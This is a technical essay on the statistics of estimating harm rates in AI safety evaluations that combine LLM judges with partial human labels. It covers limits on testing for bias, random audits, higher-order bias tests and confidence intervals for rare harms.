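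## Why no test can confirm that the bias is small

If reviewers chose which responses to label by something visible in the responses, and the evaluator has the full text of every response, then labels are missing at random given the text. The debiased estimate can still be far off, because its bias is the average product of the judge's error and the weighting error, and the evaluator knows neither. No test on the finished data set can confirm that this product is small unless the evaluator assumes that the unknown functions behind these errors are simple enough to learn.

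### What the result rules out

The bias counts as small here if it is at most a quarter of the standard error, which keeps the coverage of a 95% interval above 94%. A test of the hypothesis that the bias is small is valid if it rejects the hypothesis at most 5% of the time when it is true, however irregular the harm probabilities and labelling probabilities are. If the labelling probabilities are unknown and a sample almost never contains two responses of the same kind, then for every valid test and every sample size, there are populations in which the bias is many times the standard error but the test still rejects only about 5% of the time.

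It does not help to presume that the bias is large and look for evidence against that, as a drug regulator presumes that a new drug does not work. A procedure that wrongly certifies badly biased estimates at most 5% of the time will also certify unbiased ones only about 5% of the time.

The argument goes back to *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*, in which Robins and Ritov (1997) studied data whose chance of being missing depends on many variables. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014) returned to it in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*. In *On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters*, Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2019) showed that, without complexity assumptions, no method can put a useful upper limit on an estimator's bias or a useful lower limit on an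 interval's coverage. In a later paper, they add that no assumption-lean test of rate double robustness can be consistent either, so failing to reject that condition is not meaningful evidence that it holds.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

An example with made-up numbers proves the result. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 responses, and humans have labelled about half of them. The judge gives every response a 5% probability of being harmful, and the evaluator assumes that every response had a 50% chance of being labelled.

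In world A, both are right. Every response has a labelling probability of 0.5 and a harm probability of 0.05.

In world B, responses fall into a trillion equally common kinds, or cells. Before any data exist, a fair coin toss for each cell decides which of two pairs of probabilities it gets:

- heads: labelling probability 0.8, harm probability 0.01
- tails: labelling probability 0.2, harm probability 0.21

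The evaluator sees the text of each response, whether a human labelled it and, if so, the human's verdict. Averaging over the coin toss gives the following probabilities for a single response.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% | ½(0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21) = 2.5% |
| Labelled harmless | 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% | ½(0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79) = 47.5% |
| Unlabelled | 50% | 50% |
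| True harm rate | 5% | ½(0.01 + 0.21) = 11% |

The first three rows show everything the evaluator can observe, and they are the same in both worlds. The harm rates differ because 17% of the unlabelled responses in world B are harmful, compared with 5% in world A.

If all 10,000 responses fall into different cells, each has its own independent coin toss, so the whole data set has the same distribution in both worlds. The distribution can differ only if two responses share a cell. Those two also share a toss, so if humans labelled one, they are more likely to have labelled the other. There are about 50 million pairs of responses, and each pair has a one-in-a-trillion chance of sharing a cell, so the chance that at least one pair does is below 0.00005.

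A test that rejects 5% of the time in world A therefore rejects at most 5.005% of the time in world B, on average over the coin tosses. For at least one assignment of the cells, its rejection rate must be no higher than that average. Most assignments are nearly as hard to detect, since the test can reject more than half the time for no more than about one in ten of them. An evaluator who suspected one particular assignment could design a test for it, but that test would miss most of the others.

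The evaluator publishes about the same interval in both worlds, 5% plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. This interval is valid in world A, but in world B the estimate is on average 6 percentage points too low, more than 19 standard errors, so the interval essentially never contains the true rate.

With enough data, an evaluator could detect the uneven labelling in a world with exactly a trillion cells. Among 10 million responses, about 50 pairs would share a cell, and a few hundred such pairs would start to reveal the pattern. But in a world with a million times as many cells, the pattern would again be undetectable. No sample size is large enough for every possible world, and the evaluator doesn't know how fine the cells are.

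### Ordinary checks give the same results in both worlds

An evaluator cannot tell the two worlds apart by validating the judge on the labelled responses. In both worlds, the judge is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts 5% and 5% are harmful, and its mean squared error is 0.0475. In world A, all of that error is noise, because even someone who knew the true probabilities could not predict individual verdicts any better. In world B, 0.0064 of it is the judge's own error and the rest is noise. The data do not show how much of the total is noise and how much is the judge's own error.

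Liu and colleagues describe the same obstacle in general terms. Without complexity assumptions, nobody can consistently estimate how much a variable varies among items with the same features. No empirical test can therefore rule out that an estimate's bias stays the same size as data accumulates.

Training a better predictor on the 5,000 labels doesn't help. Almost every cell contains at most one response, so the algorithm would produce any given result equally often in world A and world B. For the same reason, a fitted model of the labelling probabilities would show no reliable departure from 0.5 in either world.

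A second annotator could tell these two worlds apart if annotators' verdicts on the same response varied at random. In world B, the harmful verdicts would be concentrated on certain responses, so two annotators would agree on them more often than in world A. This difference disappears if a further random draw fixes the verdict for each cell in advance, harmful with the probability given above, so that every annotator gives the same verdict on the same text. The second round of labels then repeats the first in both worlds, and the harm rates are still 5% and 11%.

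The judge in the example is crude, but the argument would also hold for a better one. If the evaluator divided responses by the judge's score, the same coin tosses could occur within each group.

### Known labelling probabilities exclude world B

If the evaluator labels each response with probability 0.5, no cell can have a labelling probability of 0.8 or 0.2. The harm probabilities may still vary between cells as in world B, and the judge may still predict 5% everywhere. But now 11% of the labelled responses are harmful on average, and the debiased estimate centres on 11%, with an interval of about 0.9 points either side.

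The evaluator could even use the uneven probabilities if they are recorded for each response. The weighted estimate again centres on 11%, with a wider interval of about 1.4 points either side. The evaluator need not learn anything about the trillion harm probabilities.

Knowing only that humans labelled half of the responses is not enough, because that is true in both worlds. Knowing that the labelling probabilities stay close to 0.5 is not enough either. Suppose they all lie between 0.45 and 0.55. In the worst case, half the cells have a labelling probability of 0.55 and no harm, while the other half have a labelling probability of 0.45 and a harm probability of 11.1%. Of the labelled responses, 5% would still be harmful, but the true rate would be 5.6%. The interval would contain the true rate only about 56% of the time, and almost never with ten times as much data.

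### A better estimator does not remove the problem

Since no test can vouch for the debiased estimator, an evaluator might look for a different estimator with less bias. Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, show how far this can go. They assume that some machine-learning method has produced estimates of the two unknown functions with mean squared errors of at most r and s. They assume nothing about why those estimates are accurate, such as smoothness or sparsity, and they call this setting *structure-agnostic*. For the estimators they consider, the worst-case mean squared error is at least a constant times

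r × s + 1/n

The 1/n term is ordinary sampling error. The r × s term is, up to a constant, the square of the product bound from the previous section. The standard first-order estimator, which is built the same way as the debiased one, already achieves that bound, so no other formula can reduce the worst-case bias by more than a constant factor without further assumptions about the functions.

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove this bound for the *expected conditional covariance*, which measures how strongly two variables move together among items with the same features. A harm rate is instead an average with missing labels. *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models* (Liu, Mukherjee and Robins, 2026) credits Jin and Syrgkanis (2025) with the corresponding optimality result for the average outcome under a treatment. Estimating a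 harm rate is the same mathematical problem, with "received a human label" in place of "received the treatment".

The proof uses the same method as worlds A and B. It adds small random perturbations to a known distribution so that the quantity of interest changes but the data look almost the same. In another of the paper's examples, the integral of a squared density, the number of perturbed cells must be large compared with n², much as the number of cells above had to be large compared with the number of pairs of responses.

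An interval is also hard to justify through rate double robustness. In the example, a quarter of the standard error is 0.077 percentage points. If the assumed labelling weights are typically off by 10%, the product bound guarantees a bias no larger than this only if the predicted harm probabilities are typically within 0.77 points of the true ones. The evaluator cannot check whether they are that close, because the error on labelled responses combines the predictor's mistakes with noise.

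Balakrishnan and colleagues prove a worst-case bound, and they say it allows an estimator to match the standard one in the worst case and beat it when the functions happen to be smooth. Liu and colleagues prove that, for some quantities, one such estimator is never noticeably worse than the standard one in large samples and is sometimes much better. For the expected conditional covariance, neither estimator is better in all cases. Liu and colleagues also point out that these results concern the accuracy of estimates and do not show how wide an interval should be when the errors of the learned functions are unknown.

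### Objections

The coin tosses stand for any pattern in real data that nobody has thought to check. Even the trillion cells are less strange than they sound, since 40 yes-or-no features of a response already define more than a trillion kinds. Suppose reviewers tend to skip responses that look routine, and some routine-looking responses contain a working recipe for something dangerous. Labelling and harm then vary in opposite directions, as in world B. A real pattern like this would probably be more regular than coin tosses, and a test might find it. But when a test finds nothing, the evaluator cannot tell whether there is no pattern or the test was not built to detect it.

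The objection is right that the result concerns the worst case. An evaluator may judge, perhaps correctly, that worlds like B are too improbable to worry about. That judgment comes from knowledge of how reviewers and models behave, and the interval's validity then depends on the judgment. A reader who disagrees about the reviewers has no reason to accept the interval, and the data cannot settle the disagreement.

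**Text embeddings might make the problem smooth.** An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If harm and labelling probabilities changed only gradually as the embedding changed, responses with similar embeddings could provide information about each other, and world B would be impossible.

The longer the list of features, the more gradual the change must be. Kennedy, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in a published discussion of the 2019 paper, give the known requirements for a simpler quantity, the average density of a distribution. With d features, the standard estimator reaches the usual 1/√n accuracy if the density has more than d/2 derivatives. A more elaborate estimator, which also corrects part of the bias, needs more than d/4. This lower requirement means more than 3.75 derivatives for the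 15 text features that Guerdan and colleagues used, and more than 192 for an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size.

With less smoothness than this, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4s/(4s + d)), where n is the sample size, s is the number of derivatives and d is the number of features. With two derivatives and 15 features, halving the error takes about seven times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate. With 768 features, it takes 2⁹⁷ times as much, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹. For treatment effects, Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the rate lies between this one and a slower one, depending on what is known about the distribution of the features.

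Real texts may occupy only a small part of the embedding space, which would reduce the effective number of features and might make the approach workable. But this is another complexity assumption, and it is doubtful for safety data, because an embedding trained to capture the topic may place a harmless answer close to the same answer with one dangerous sentence added.

One objection is that doubting an interval is pointless without a better one to offer. Liu and colleagues answer it by contrasting two social norms. Under the "parental" norm, people with nothing positive to contribute should not criticise others. Under the "skeptic's" norm, such people still have a duty to criticise. Liu and colleagues accept that they have nothing to offer by the parental norm, because they cannot supply a better interval without complexity assumptions.

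They also concede that warning an analyst that the interval would fail if the assumptions were false isn't enough, because the analyst will reply that the assumptions are reasonable. So they build tests that can sometimes show from the data that the assumptions are false. Kennedy and colleagues, whose comments are answered in a *Rejoinder* (2020), do not dispute the impossibility result, but they see little harm in a test that fails to reject, since it leaves the analyst no worse off. That is true only if nobody presents the failure to reject as a validation. A safety team that published "our interval passed a bias test" would be claiming a validation that the impossibility result rules out.

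The complaint is weaker in AI evaluation than in medicine, where Liu and colleagues' examples come from. Epidemiologists often cannot go back and assign past patients to treatments at random, but an evaluator who still has the logged responses can usually draw a new random sample and pay people to label it.

### What a random audit buys

In a random audit, the evaluator draws fresh responses from the population with known probabilities and has humans label all of them. Subtracting the audit's harm rate from the old estimate gives an unbiased estimate of the old method's bias, without assumptions about the judge or the earlier reviewers. The impossibility result does not apply because the audit adds new data with known labelling probabilities.

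Suppose the original 10,000 responses came from a log of many millions, and the evaluator wants the harm rate for the whole log. In world B, an audit of 500 responses would find about 55 harmful ones, while the old estimate of 5% predicts 25. The audit would detect this discrepancy about 99% of the time. That makes the 500 labels well worth collecting, and teams that rely on labels chosen in unknown ways should do at least this much.

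A small audit cannot confirm that the old interval is valid, though. Suppose the old estimates centre on 5% but the true rate is 6%. The difference between the audit and the old estimate would not be statistically significant more than four times out of five, so the evaluator would usually keep the old interval. Yet that interval would contain the true rate only about 10% of the time, because the bias is more than three times the old estimate's standard error.

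Confirming that the bias is small takes far more labels. The old standard error is 0.31 percentage points, and a quarter of it is 0.077. Even if the evaluator knew exactly what value the old estimates centre on, the audit would have to determine the true harm rate to within 0.077 points. With a harm rate near 5% and m audit labels, this requires

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/m) = 0.00077

which gives m ≈ 307,000. This is about 61 times the original 5,000 labels, because the audit's margin of error, at 1.96 standard errors, must be no more than a quarter of the old standard error, and (1.96 × 4)² is about 61.

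An evaluator with 307,000 randomly chosen labels no longer needs the old estimate. The audit alone gives an interval of ±0.08 points, about eight times narrower than the one it was meant to check. An evaluator who only wants the precision of the old interval needs about 5,000 random labels, the same number as before. Replacing the questionable interval with a valid one of the same width therefore takes about one sixtieth as many labels as confirming that the questionable one was valid.

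The old labels can still reduce the number of random labels needed if the evaluator uses them to train the judge before drawing the random sample. If this extra training halved the variance of the residuals, and the judge graded a very large number of responses, about 2,500 random labels would give the same precision as 5,000 without the training.

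## Tests that can refute a claim of validity

An evaluator who cannot collect new random labels, or an outsider who has only the published data, can still look for evidence that an interval is wrong. Liu and colleagues, who showed that no test can confirm an interval's validity, built tests that can refute the usual argument for it. In large samples, these tests reject a sound argument at most 5% of the time, however irregular the harm and labelling probabilities are. A failure to reject is very weak evidence that the argument is sound, because each test detects only the errors that a chosen list of features can pick up.

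### What the test can refute

An interval's validity involves three hypotheses that are easy to confuse. In each, δ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses.

- The interval covers the true harm rate nearly as often as it should, with δ setting the shortfall that the analyst will accept.
- The bias is small, meaning at most δ standard errors.
- The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the bias is small, again meaning at most δ standard errors. This bound is the typical size of the judge's error multiplied by the typical size of the weighting error.

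If the estimates are roughly normal and the standard error is right, coverage is good if and only if the bias is small. A small bound on the bias guarantees this, but the bias can be small even when the bound is large, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Analysts who appeal to rate double robustness argue that the interval is valid because the bound is small. For a harm rate, this is the only one of the three claims that a test can refute without further assumptions. A rejection therefore removes the analyst's argument but does not prove that the interval is invalid. Liu and colleagues (2019) argue that nobody then has a substantive or philosophical reason to keep trusting the interval. That seems right for an analyst who has no other argument, but some do. Some newer estimators learn the two unknown functions from separate parts of the training data and, under very specific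 assumptions, have a small bias even when the bound is large. An analyst who relies on those assumptions would not be surprised by a rejection.

Rate double robustness describes what happens as the sample grows, so no finite data set can strictly contradict it. Liu and colleagues handle this by convention. They ask the analyst to name a δ for the actual sample size, and count the claim as refuted if the test rejects at that δ. The choice depends on how much undercoverage the analyst will tolerate:

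| Bias in standard errors (δ) | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.75 | 80.6% | 88.3% |
| 1.5 | 55.6% | 67.7% |

A rejection at a larger δ is stronger evidence, but it is harder to obtain.

### Pairing residuals with labelling surprises

When almost every response is the only one of its kind, nobody can measure the judge's error or the weighting error for a single kind. The test measures them for broad features instead:

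1. Choose k features of a response, such as its length, its topic and the judge's score, and write them as a list of numbers z.
2. For each labelled response, compute the residual Y − f.
3. For every response, labelled or not, compute the *labelling surprise* L/q − 1, where q is the labelling probability that the evaluator assumed. If q is 0.0095, the surprise is about 104 for a labelled response and −1 for an unlabelled one.
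4. Multiply each residual by the surprise of every other response, and weight the product by how similar the two responses are in their features.
5. Average over all pairs.

With N responses in total, the formula is

estimated bias = 1/(N(N − 1)) × sum over all pairs i ≠ j of L_i(Y_i − f_i) × (z_iᵀ M⁻¹ z_j) × (L_j/q_j − 1)

The middle factor is the similarity weight. The k × k matrix M is the average of L × zzᵀ and measures how the features vary together among labelled responses. Its inverse prevents double-counting of evidence when two features overlap.

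The two responses in a pair must be different. Only labelled responses have residuals, and a labelled response's surprise is always positive, so pairing a response with itself would make every group look overlabelled. The calculation relies on the average of the product equalling the product of the averages, which is true when the two responses are independent.

The result estimates the part of the bias that the k features capture, or the *estimable bias* for short. The test rejects if

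|estimated bias| − 1.96 × (its standard error) > δ × (standard error of the harm rate estimate)

### Long and short conversations

In the earlier conversation example, reviewers labelled long conversations ten times as often as short ones, but the evaluator assumed that they had labelled all conversations equally often. Suppose one feature equals 1 for long conversations and 0 for short ones, and a second feature does the reverse. The similarity weight is then zero unless the two conversations are both long or both short, which simplifies the formula. For each group, the formula multiplies the average residual by the difference between the group's share of the labels and its share of all conversations.

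| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Average residual among labelled | 6 points | 0 |
| Share of the labels | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Share of all conversations | 10% | 90% |
| Difference in shares | +42.6% | −42.6% |
| Contribution to the bias | 2.56 points | 0 |

The whole bias of 2.56 percentage points is estimable. Subtracting it from the estimate of 4.46% gives the true rate of 1.9%, as stratifying by length would.

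The standard error is about 0.66 points for the estimated bias and 0.75 points for the harm rate estimate. In a typical sample, the left side of the test is 2.56 − 1.96 × 0.66, or about 1.27 points. This is 1.7 standard errors of the harm rate estimate, so the test rejects for any δ up to 1.7. With δ = 0.75, it rejects in about 86% of samples.

Length accounts for both errors in this example, but the test would still have found the whole bias if the features had captured only one of them. For instance, if the features fully describe where the judge errs, any further pattern in the labelling is multiplied by a remaining error of zero and adds no bias.

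An outsider can test whether reviewers chose conversations uniformly at random without seeing the residuals. Of 950 labels drawn uniformly, about 95 would belong to long conversations, give or take 9, but here 500 do. This refutes uniform labelling, but it doesn't show that the estimate is biased, because the judge might make no errors that matter. Neither check detects selection based on unrecorded facts.

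### Cancellation, and quantities for which it cannot happen

In the earlier variant of this example, the judge's predictions are 6 points too low for half of the long conversations and 6 points too high for the other half, so the estimate has no bias. Suppose the two halves are about different topics, and the evaluator runs the test with poorly chosen features that separate long conversations on the first topic from everything else.

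The first group has an average residual of 6 points and makes up 26.3% of the labels but 5% of the conversations, so it contributes 1.28 points of bias. The rest have an average residual of −2.1 points and are underrepresented by the same 21.3 percentage points, so they contribute another 0.46. The estimable bias is therefore 1.74 points, and the bias that these features miss is −1.74. With enough labels, the test would reject. The rejection would be correct about the bound, which is 3.7 points in the version that Liu and colleagues use, where kinds of response are weighted by their labelling probability. But the interval is valid, because the two biases cancel. Subtracting only the estimable bias would make the estimate 1.74 points too low.

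In the 2019 paper, Liu and colleagues propose an extra assumption, *faithfulness*, that rules out such near-perfect cancellation. One version requires the total bias to be at least 15% of the estimable bias. The requirement fails only if the missed part lies between −0.85 and −1.15 times the estimable part. If it holds, a rejection at δ = 10 implies a bias above 1.5 standard errors, and so coverage below 55.6% for a nominal 90% interval. Exact cancellation does look like a coincidence, but Liu and colleagues admit that ruling it out by assumption fits badly with the aim of refuting intervals without unverifiable assumptions.

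For some other quantities, the parts of the bias cannot cancel. Suppose an evaluator uses the judge's mean squared error on randomly labelled responses to estimate how much human verdicts vary among responses of the same kind. The estimate is too high by the average square of the judge's error function. Because a square is never negative, no part of this bias can offset another. The estimable bias therefore cannot exceed the whole bias, and adding features can only bring it closer. Quantities with this property form the *monotone bias class*, and for them a rejection refutes the claim that the interval itself is valid. A harm rate is not in the class, because its bias is a product of two different errors, which can be negative.

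Kennedy and colleagues point out that the property depends on both the estimator and the quantity. An evaluator could train two judges on separate samples and average the product of their residuals instead of squaring one judge's residual. The bias would then be the average product of the two judges' errors, in which positive and negative products can cancel.

Within the monotone class, the analyst can also calculate an *upper confidence bound on coverage*. Let d be the smallest bias that the data support, in standard errors of the main estimate:

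d = (estimated bias − 1.28 × its standard error) / (standard error of the main estimate)

If d is positive, then with 90% confidence the true coverage of a nominal 90% interval is at most

Φ(1.645 − d) − Φ(−1.645 − d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If d is 1.5, for example, the interval covers the truth at most 55.6% of the time. This tells a reader more than a bare rejection does. There is no equally useful bound for a harm rate, whose true bias may be smaller than the estimable part.

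### How many features

More features can capture more of the bias, but they also add noise. With k features and n labels, when humans label only a small share of the responses, this noise is roughly √(k/n) times the standard error of the harm rate estimate. At k = n it is as large as that standard error, so the test would miss biases large enough to invalidate the interval. The number of labels also limits the number of features because the evaluator has to estimate the matrix M from labelled responses, and with more features than labels the estimated matrix has no inverse. More unlabelled responses do not help, because M describes the labelled ones.

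Liu and colleagues (2023) keep k on the order of n/(log n)² because larger matrices easily become numerically unstable. For 950 labels, that suggests about 20 features, far fewer than the 768 numbers in a common text embedding.

Even with k well below n, the error in the estimated matrix matters. It adds a bias to the second-order formula that may be larger than the formula's own noise, in which case the test could reject sound arguments too often. The third-order correction in the 2023 paper removes most of this bias by averaging over triples of responses. The third response, l, provides a fresh measurement of the matrix. If M̂ is the estimate, the correction replaces M̂⁻¹ in the formula with

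M̂⁻¹ − M̂⁻¹ (L_l z_l z_lᵀ − M̂) M̂⁻¹

With a single feature, M is a single number. If M̂ is 10% too small, 1/M̂ is 11% too large, but the corrected value is on average only 1.2% too small. Liu and colleagues prove that the corrected test controls false rejections in large samples if k log k is small compared with n. Their proof needs mild conditions, such as bounded features and no near-duplicate features, but not smoothness or sparsity. The 2019 paper avoided the problem by treating the matrix as known, which was reasonable because the matrix for the quantities it studied depends only on the features, not on who was labelled.

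### Which features

Kennedy and colleagues emphasise that a bad choice of features weakens the test but does not make it reject sound arguments too often. They suggest learning the features from data. On a separate sample, the analyst trains several algorithms, such as random forests and the lasso (a regression method that favours simple formulas), to predict the residuals, then uses the predictions as features. For a judge, this means training several models to predict where it errs and testing whether humans labelled those responses unusually often or rarely. If any of the models, or a weighted combination of them, predicts the judge's errors well, the test will find most of the bias.

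This fits the limit on k, because ten trained models give only ten features regardless of the text's length. But training the models requires labels, and the evaluator cannot reuse those labels in the test. Liu and colleagues mention a related idea for future work, taking features from the last layers of a neural network trained to predict the residuals.

They also suggest trying several feature lists. An evaluator who tries ten lists and reports only the one that leads to a rejection will refute sound arguments too often, so each test should use a stricter threshold, such as 0.5% instead of 5%.

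### The two-world example again

No practical list of features would reveal the bias in the example of worlds A and B, which produce the same data but have harm rates of 5% and 11%. In world B, a separate coin toss decides the labelling and harm probabilities for each of a trillion kinds of response. If the evaluator sorts the responses into 1,000 topics, each topic contains about a billion kinds, half with one pair of probabilities and half with the other. In every topic, humans have labelled about half the responses, as the evaluator assumed, and about 5% of the labelled ones are harmful, as the judge predicted. The average residual and the average surprise are both zero apart from sampling noise, so the estimable bias is zero, although the true bias is −6 points.

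Sorting by length or by a trained model's output would not change this, because the coin tosses are unrelated to both. A feature for each kind of response would capture the whole bias, but there would be a trillion features and about 5,000 labels, so almost no labeled response could be paired with another of the same kind.

### The 2019 simulation

The 2019 paper includes a simulation in which the bias is large and the test works well. The simulation estimates an expected conditional variance, which is how much a variable varies, on average, among items with the same features, rather than a harm rate estimated by a judge. This variance is in the monotone bias class. Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on 5,000 items, then drew 100 fresh samples of 5,000. They chose a true function so rough that even a predictor with the best possible learning rate would leave a large bias.

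The true value was 1, but the estimates averaged 1.229, and the nominal 90% intervals never contained the true value. Liu and colleagues report the standard deviation of these estimates as 0.0161 in one set of results and 0.0252 in another, although both sets use the same estimator. The bias of 0.229 is about 14 standard deviations using the first figure and about 9 using the second. The second figure fits the reported rejection rates better.

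They ran a one-sided test at the 10% level with different numbers of wavelets, which are short wave-shaped functions, as features. They also subtracted the estimated bias and checked the coverage of the corrected intervals. These are the results when the feature matrix is known:

| Features (k) | Bias found, out of 0.229 | Rejections, δ = 0.75 | Rejections, δ = 1.5 | Coverage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
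| 64 | 0.046 | 99% | 44% | 0% |
| 128 | 0.048 | 100% | 54% | 0% |
| 256 | 0.125 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 0.129 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.161 | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| 4,096 | 0.180 | 100% | 100% | 46% |

Detecting the bias was much easier than removing it. With 256 features, the test always rejected, but the corrected interval never covered the truth because almost half the bias remained. If we put the average results and the larger standard deviation into the formula for the upper confidence bound, the bound on coverage is about 59% with 64 features and below 1% with 256. Liu and colleagues calculated the bound with 2,048 features and got nearly 0% in all 100 samples.

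With an estimated matrix instead, coverage after correction with 4,096 features was 90%, the nominal level. This looks like luck, because the error in the estimated matrix happened to offset the bias that the features missed. The statistic averaged 0.225, but it should have averaged about 0.180, the bias that those features capture. The number of features, k = 4,096, was also far closer to the number of items, n = 5,000, than the later theory allows.

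For quantities in the monotone class, an analyst who knows the matrix can keep adding features beyond n, which further reduces the bias but widens the interval. Liu and colleagues give a sequence of tests for when to stop. The analyst stops at the first interval for which longer feature lists provide no significant evidence of excess bias, but this lack of evidence does not show that the interval is valid.

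### Simulations for a mean with missing labels

The simulations in the 2023 paper are closer to AI evaluation because their target is the average of an outcome that is missing at random for some items, as human labels may be. Liu and colleagues used four background variables, 50,000 items for training and 50,000 for estimation, and repeated each simulation 100 times. The outcome and labelling functions were very rough in one setup and smoother in the other. The table gives results for 512 wavelet features with the third-order correction.

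| | Rough functions | Smoother functions |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in standard errors | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Coverage of nominal 90% interval | 0% | 83% |
| Share of the bias found | 72% | 54% |
| Rejections, δ = 0.75 | 100% | 0% |
| Coverage after correction | 81% | 99% |

In the smoother setup, the bias was 1.1 standard errors, above the tolerance of 0.75, but the test rejected in none of the 100 samples. The features picked up only about half of the bias, and that half was below the tolerance. An analyst who concluded that the bias was within tolerance would have been wrong, even though the sample was large and the features suited the functions. Doubling the number of features to 1,024 did not help.

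The corrected intervals in that setup covered the true value 99% of the time, well above the nominal 90%, so their estimated standard errors were probably too large. The third-order correction made little difference in either setup. With rough functions and 512 features, the second-order formula with the true matrix recovered 74% of the bias, compared with 72% for the corrected formula with an estimated matrix.

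### Using the tests on AI judges

No published study appears to have applied these tests to estimates from language-model judges. The 2023 paper is intended for analysts at large technology companies who estimate treatment effects from observational data, and its simulations do not involve text.

An outside checker could run these tests without access to the judge or knowledge of how it was trained. The checker needs each response's features, the judge's prediction, the assumed labelling probability and the human label if there is one. A safety team could publish all of this without releasing the responses, but the checker could then use only the features the team had chosen to record.

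Sample size is a bigger obstacle. The guarantee on false rejections relies on a normal approximation, which Liu and colleagues checked with 50,000 items and a continuous outcome. A safety evaluation may have only a few hundred labels, nearly all of them "harmless", and nobody has shown how often the test would wrongly reject on such data. Until someone has, simple comparisons between a few large groups, such as long and short conversations, are easier to trust than a test with dozens of features.

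## Few labels and rare harms: intervals that fail without bias

Random labelling makes the debiased estimate correct on average, but a Wald interval also requires a reliable standard error. Evaluators estimate the standard error from the same small labelled sample, and with a yes-or-no judge, they can tell how large the judge's errors are only from its disagreements with the human labels. When harms are rare and the judge is good, the sample may contain one or two disagreements, or none.

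### A sample with no disagreements

Llama Guard 3 disagrees with the human label on 23 of Wan and colleagues' 1,040 responses, with 3 misses and 20 false alarms. If an evaluator draws 50 responses at random for human labelling, there is about a 32% chance that the sample contains none of the 23. Every residual is then zero, and so is the estimated standard error. The evaluator reports the judge's own rate, 6.25%, with a confidence interval of zero width, although the human rate is 4.6%.

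The estimator is still unbiased because errors from other samples go in the opposite direction. The estimate drops to 4.25% with one false alarm among the 50 labels and to 2.25% with two. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% Wald intervals, calculated over all possible random samples from this population.

| Human labels | Chance of no disagreement | Coverage, debiased estimate | Coverage, human labels alone |
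|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32% | 68% | 91% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 92% | 92% |

At 50 labels, using the judge makes the interval much less reliable. The normal approximation works poorly when the sample contains few of the events that determine the variance. Without the judge, these are harmful responses, which average 2.3 per sample. With the judge, they are disagreements between the judge and the human labels, which average only 1.1. A more accurate judge makes this worse, because humans must label more responses to find one of its mistakes. At 200 labels, most of the remaining failures come from samples with one or two disagreements.

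The bootstrap does not help here. It draws new samples from the labelled one and uses the spread of the resulting estimates, but when all 50 residuals are zero, every resample gives the same estimate. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels per stratum or batch for intervals that rely on the normal approximation, and the bootstrap for smaller samples. But 50 labels are too few for the normal approximation when disagreements are rare.

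### Counting events instead of labels

McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated how often the Wald interval for a simple proportion contains the true rate when the event is rare. With 600 observations, coverage is 94.5% at a true rate of 10% and 93.1% at 1%. At 0.1%, it falls to 45.2%, because more than half of all samples contain no event and give an interval of 0% to 0%.

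They recommend a margin of error between a tenth and a half of the rate. A margin of half the rate requires about 1,500 observations at a rate of 1%, and about 15,000 at 0.1%. Each sample contains about 15 events on average, and the Wald interval then covers the true rate about 93% of the time.

Harm rates of a few percent or less are common in safety data. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports 1,535 harmful cases among 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses, or 3.7%. A random sample of 50 such pairs would contain no harmful case about 15% of the time.

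Evaluators who use a judge should calculate how many disagreements between the judge and the human labels to expect in their sample. Suppose the harm rate is 0.5% and the evaluator wants a margin of 0.25 percentage points. Without a judge, the evaluator would need about 3,060 human labels, which would include about 15 harmful responses. With a judge that errs on 0.25% of responses, the variance formula gives about 1,540 labels, but these would contain fewer than four disagreements on average. With a judge that errs on 0.125% of responses, the formula gives only 770 labels, and 38% of such samples would contain no disagreements. The formula can therefore give sample sizes at which its own interval is unreliable.

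### Simulations with small samples

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared interval methods for small evaluations and built the recommended ones into a Python package, evalstats. The simulations for yes-or-no outcomes without a judge used 12 true rates from 2% to 98% and sample sizes up to 100, with 2,000 simulated data sets for each combination of rate and sample size. The table shows results for nominal 95% intervals.

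| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst setting | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 points |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 points |

Average coverage of the Wald interval rose from 69% with 15 observations to 87.5% with 50 and 91% with 100. The two better methods test whether each candidate rate is compatible with the data. The Wilson interval contains every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed proportion, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval excludes a rate if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, is below 2.5%. Neither has zero width when the sample contains no events.

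Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 observations. Merad and colleagues, however, recommend the bootstrap for small samples. Arawjo's evidence is more relevant to rare harms because it includes rates as low as 2%, while GLIDE's coverage tests used rates near one half.

### Why guaranteed coverage is possible at all

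The Clopper–Pearson interval is valid at every sample size because the outcome can only be 0 or 1, so anything that shifts the average substantially must affect enough responses to have a good chance of appearing in the sample. For example, to raise a harm rate by 10 percentage points, at least 10% of responses must change from harmless to harmful, and a random sample of 50 would miss all of them only 0.5% of the time.

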